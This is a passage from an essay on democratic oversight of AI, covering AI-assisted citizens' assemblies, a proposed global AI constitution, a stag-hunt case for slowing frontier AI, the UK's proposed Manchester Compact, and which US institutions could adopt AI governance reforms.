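A preference of 56 percent is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system also could not check whether anyone's claims were true. It looked for wording people would endorse, which is useful for finding common ground but could produce a vague statement when a question requires a hard choice. Most importantly, the groups had no power. If their statements had decided the voting age, organised interests would have had a reason to flood the discussion.

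Two years later, Bakker suggested that leading AI models could help produce a global constitution for AI. Landemore has developed this into a three-stage plan, with each stage slower and more thorough than the one before. First, AI chatbots would question hundreds of millions of users and draft a short statement of what people want from AI and what it should never do. Participants in a live online deliberation would then debate the draft with one another and revise it. In the third stage, local and national citizens' assemblies would meet, followed by a global assembly that would approve, amend or replace the text.

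Anthropic and Meta have both run pilots that consulted the public, but neither gave the public a lasting role. Landemore describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. In 2022, Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries deliberate online about harassment in virtual reality.

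Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents AI as a way to include more people than most citizens' assemblies, which usually have tens or hundreds of members. But a large group can be less representative than a small one. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose, but he won 46 of the 48 states. A random sample of 200 people would usually come within about seven percentage points of the true figure, whereas even a billion chatbot users could be a biased sample. Landemore accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy and that the models might skew the draft towards values that are often more secular or individualist than most people's.

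### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed an assembly on the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to give outside evaluators much the same access to their systems as employees have, and both companies' chief executives had called for a slower pace. But no company wants to slow down alone, nor does the United States or China.

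Landemore and Tang compare the companies and countries to hunters in a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Together the hunters can catch a stag that will feed everyone for days. But if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag will escape. All of them prefer the stag, so they need to trust one another more than they need force.

That confidence has to be high when there are many hunters. If a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 4, a hunter with one partner should stay if the partner is at least 40 percent likely to stay. With four partners who decide independently, each must be about 80 percent likely to stay, which gives a 41 percent chance that all four do (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Landemore and Tang want evaluators to check that companies keep to the agreed pace, and the assembly to act as a witness that every side can believe.

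The stag hunt comparison fails if one side would rather race even when the other cooperates. Trump said in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A leader who believes this would race even if he were certain that China would slow down, and no witness could change his mind. An assembly might still make racing politically riskier for him if voters took its conclusions seriously.

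Past citizens' assemblies have mattered when politicians acted on their recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, recommended allowing abortion. The government called a referendum, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in 2018. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but then weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

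*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a narrower role that could suit assemblies better. They could set the limits of emergency action before an emergency and judge afterwards whether officials had stayed within them. Officials could still act quickly, and the citizens reviewing their conduct would have no government careers to protect.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

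Heads of government could adopt such principles without asking their legislatures, which is an advantage when legislatures are deadlocked. But the G20 cannot enforce them, and its members include the United States, whose president opposes robust regulation of AI. Britain and the United States also declined to sign a similar declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Human control can also exist without democratic control. A dictator with an army of obedient machines would fully meet a requirement for human control, and several G20 governments could sign a promise to keep humans in charge without giving their own citizens any more power. The provisions on disclosure and independent checks could do more for self-government if citizens and opposition parties could see the results. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants such international talks to include public deliberation.

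Britain's choice also shows that a country can lack an AI law for reasons other than deadlock. The government has a large majority, and a parliamentary committee asked in September for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham nevertheless indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

### Can failing legislatures pass the reforms?

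Most of the stronger remedies require Congress to pass a law, but the argument for them starts from Congress's failure to legislate. Even *Lawfare*'s scholars, who have drawn up a long list of possible reforms, write that a wider revival of congressional assertiveness "does not seem imminent". Congress does not lack public support for acting. Hendrix found five national polls in 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 percent wanted federal regulation immediately.

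Other bodies could adopt some of the remedies without Congress, but those remedies are mostly easier to undo.

| Who must act | What they could adopt | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, by statute | Prior approval, expiring emergencies, monitoring of the executive's AI, compulsory tests for law-following | A later Congress, or a president who reads the law narrowly |
| Courts | A right to an explanation of automated decisions, limits on vague grants of power | Higher courts |
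| Agencies | Tests before use, several suppliers for military AI, appeals staffed by people | The president, at any time |
| AI companies | Rules against helping with power grabs, audits for hidden loyalties | Their own executives, or a government that threatens them |

Courts have already used existing law to limit how governments use algorithms. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to explain the resulting cuts because it considered the formula a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the system violated the constitutional right to due process. The ruling took four years, and it came only because families found lawyers and sued.

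State legislatures are less gridlocked than Congress, and they can regulate AI companies and how their own police and benefit offices use AI. But they can't tell a president how to use AI in the federal government. Congress might make more progress on that if its rules took effect only under the next president. The amendment limiting presidents to two terms exempted Harry Truman, who was in office when Congress proposed it. Forethought makes the related point that when leaders don't know who will hold power next, they all have reason to want protection. But delaying the rules would leave the current president unrestrained until 2029.

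Rozenshtein replies to the pessimists that lawyers and legislators have restrained presidents before. In November 1973, with the Watergate scandal growing, Congress overrode Richard Nixon's veto of a law limiting his power to wage war. Many Republicans voted against their own president, and the override passed by 284 to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate. After a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed spying on Americans, Congress created a special court in 1978 to approve surveillance in national security cases.

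These reforms restrained presidents for years but weakened over time. Presidents of both parties have used military force without the approval that the 1973 law was meant to require, and from 2006 the surveillance court itself approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Even so, a reform would be well worth having if it lasted only through the period when governments were first adopting powerful AI.

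The next scandal would be less certain to come to light in an automated White House. Mark Felt, the second most senior official at the FBI, helped reporters follow the Watergate story, and John Dean, Nixon's lawyer, testified against him. Recordings made in Nixon's own office finally forced him out, but Congress learned of the recording system only because an aide, Alexander Butterfield, answered a question truthfully in July 1973. An automated White House would keep far better records than Nixon's tapes, but Congress would need a legal right to read them while people inside could still tell it where to look.
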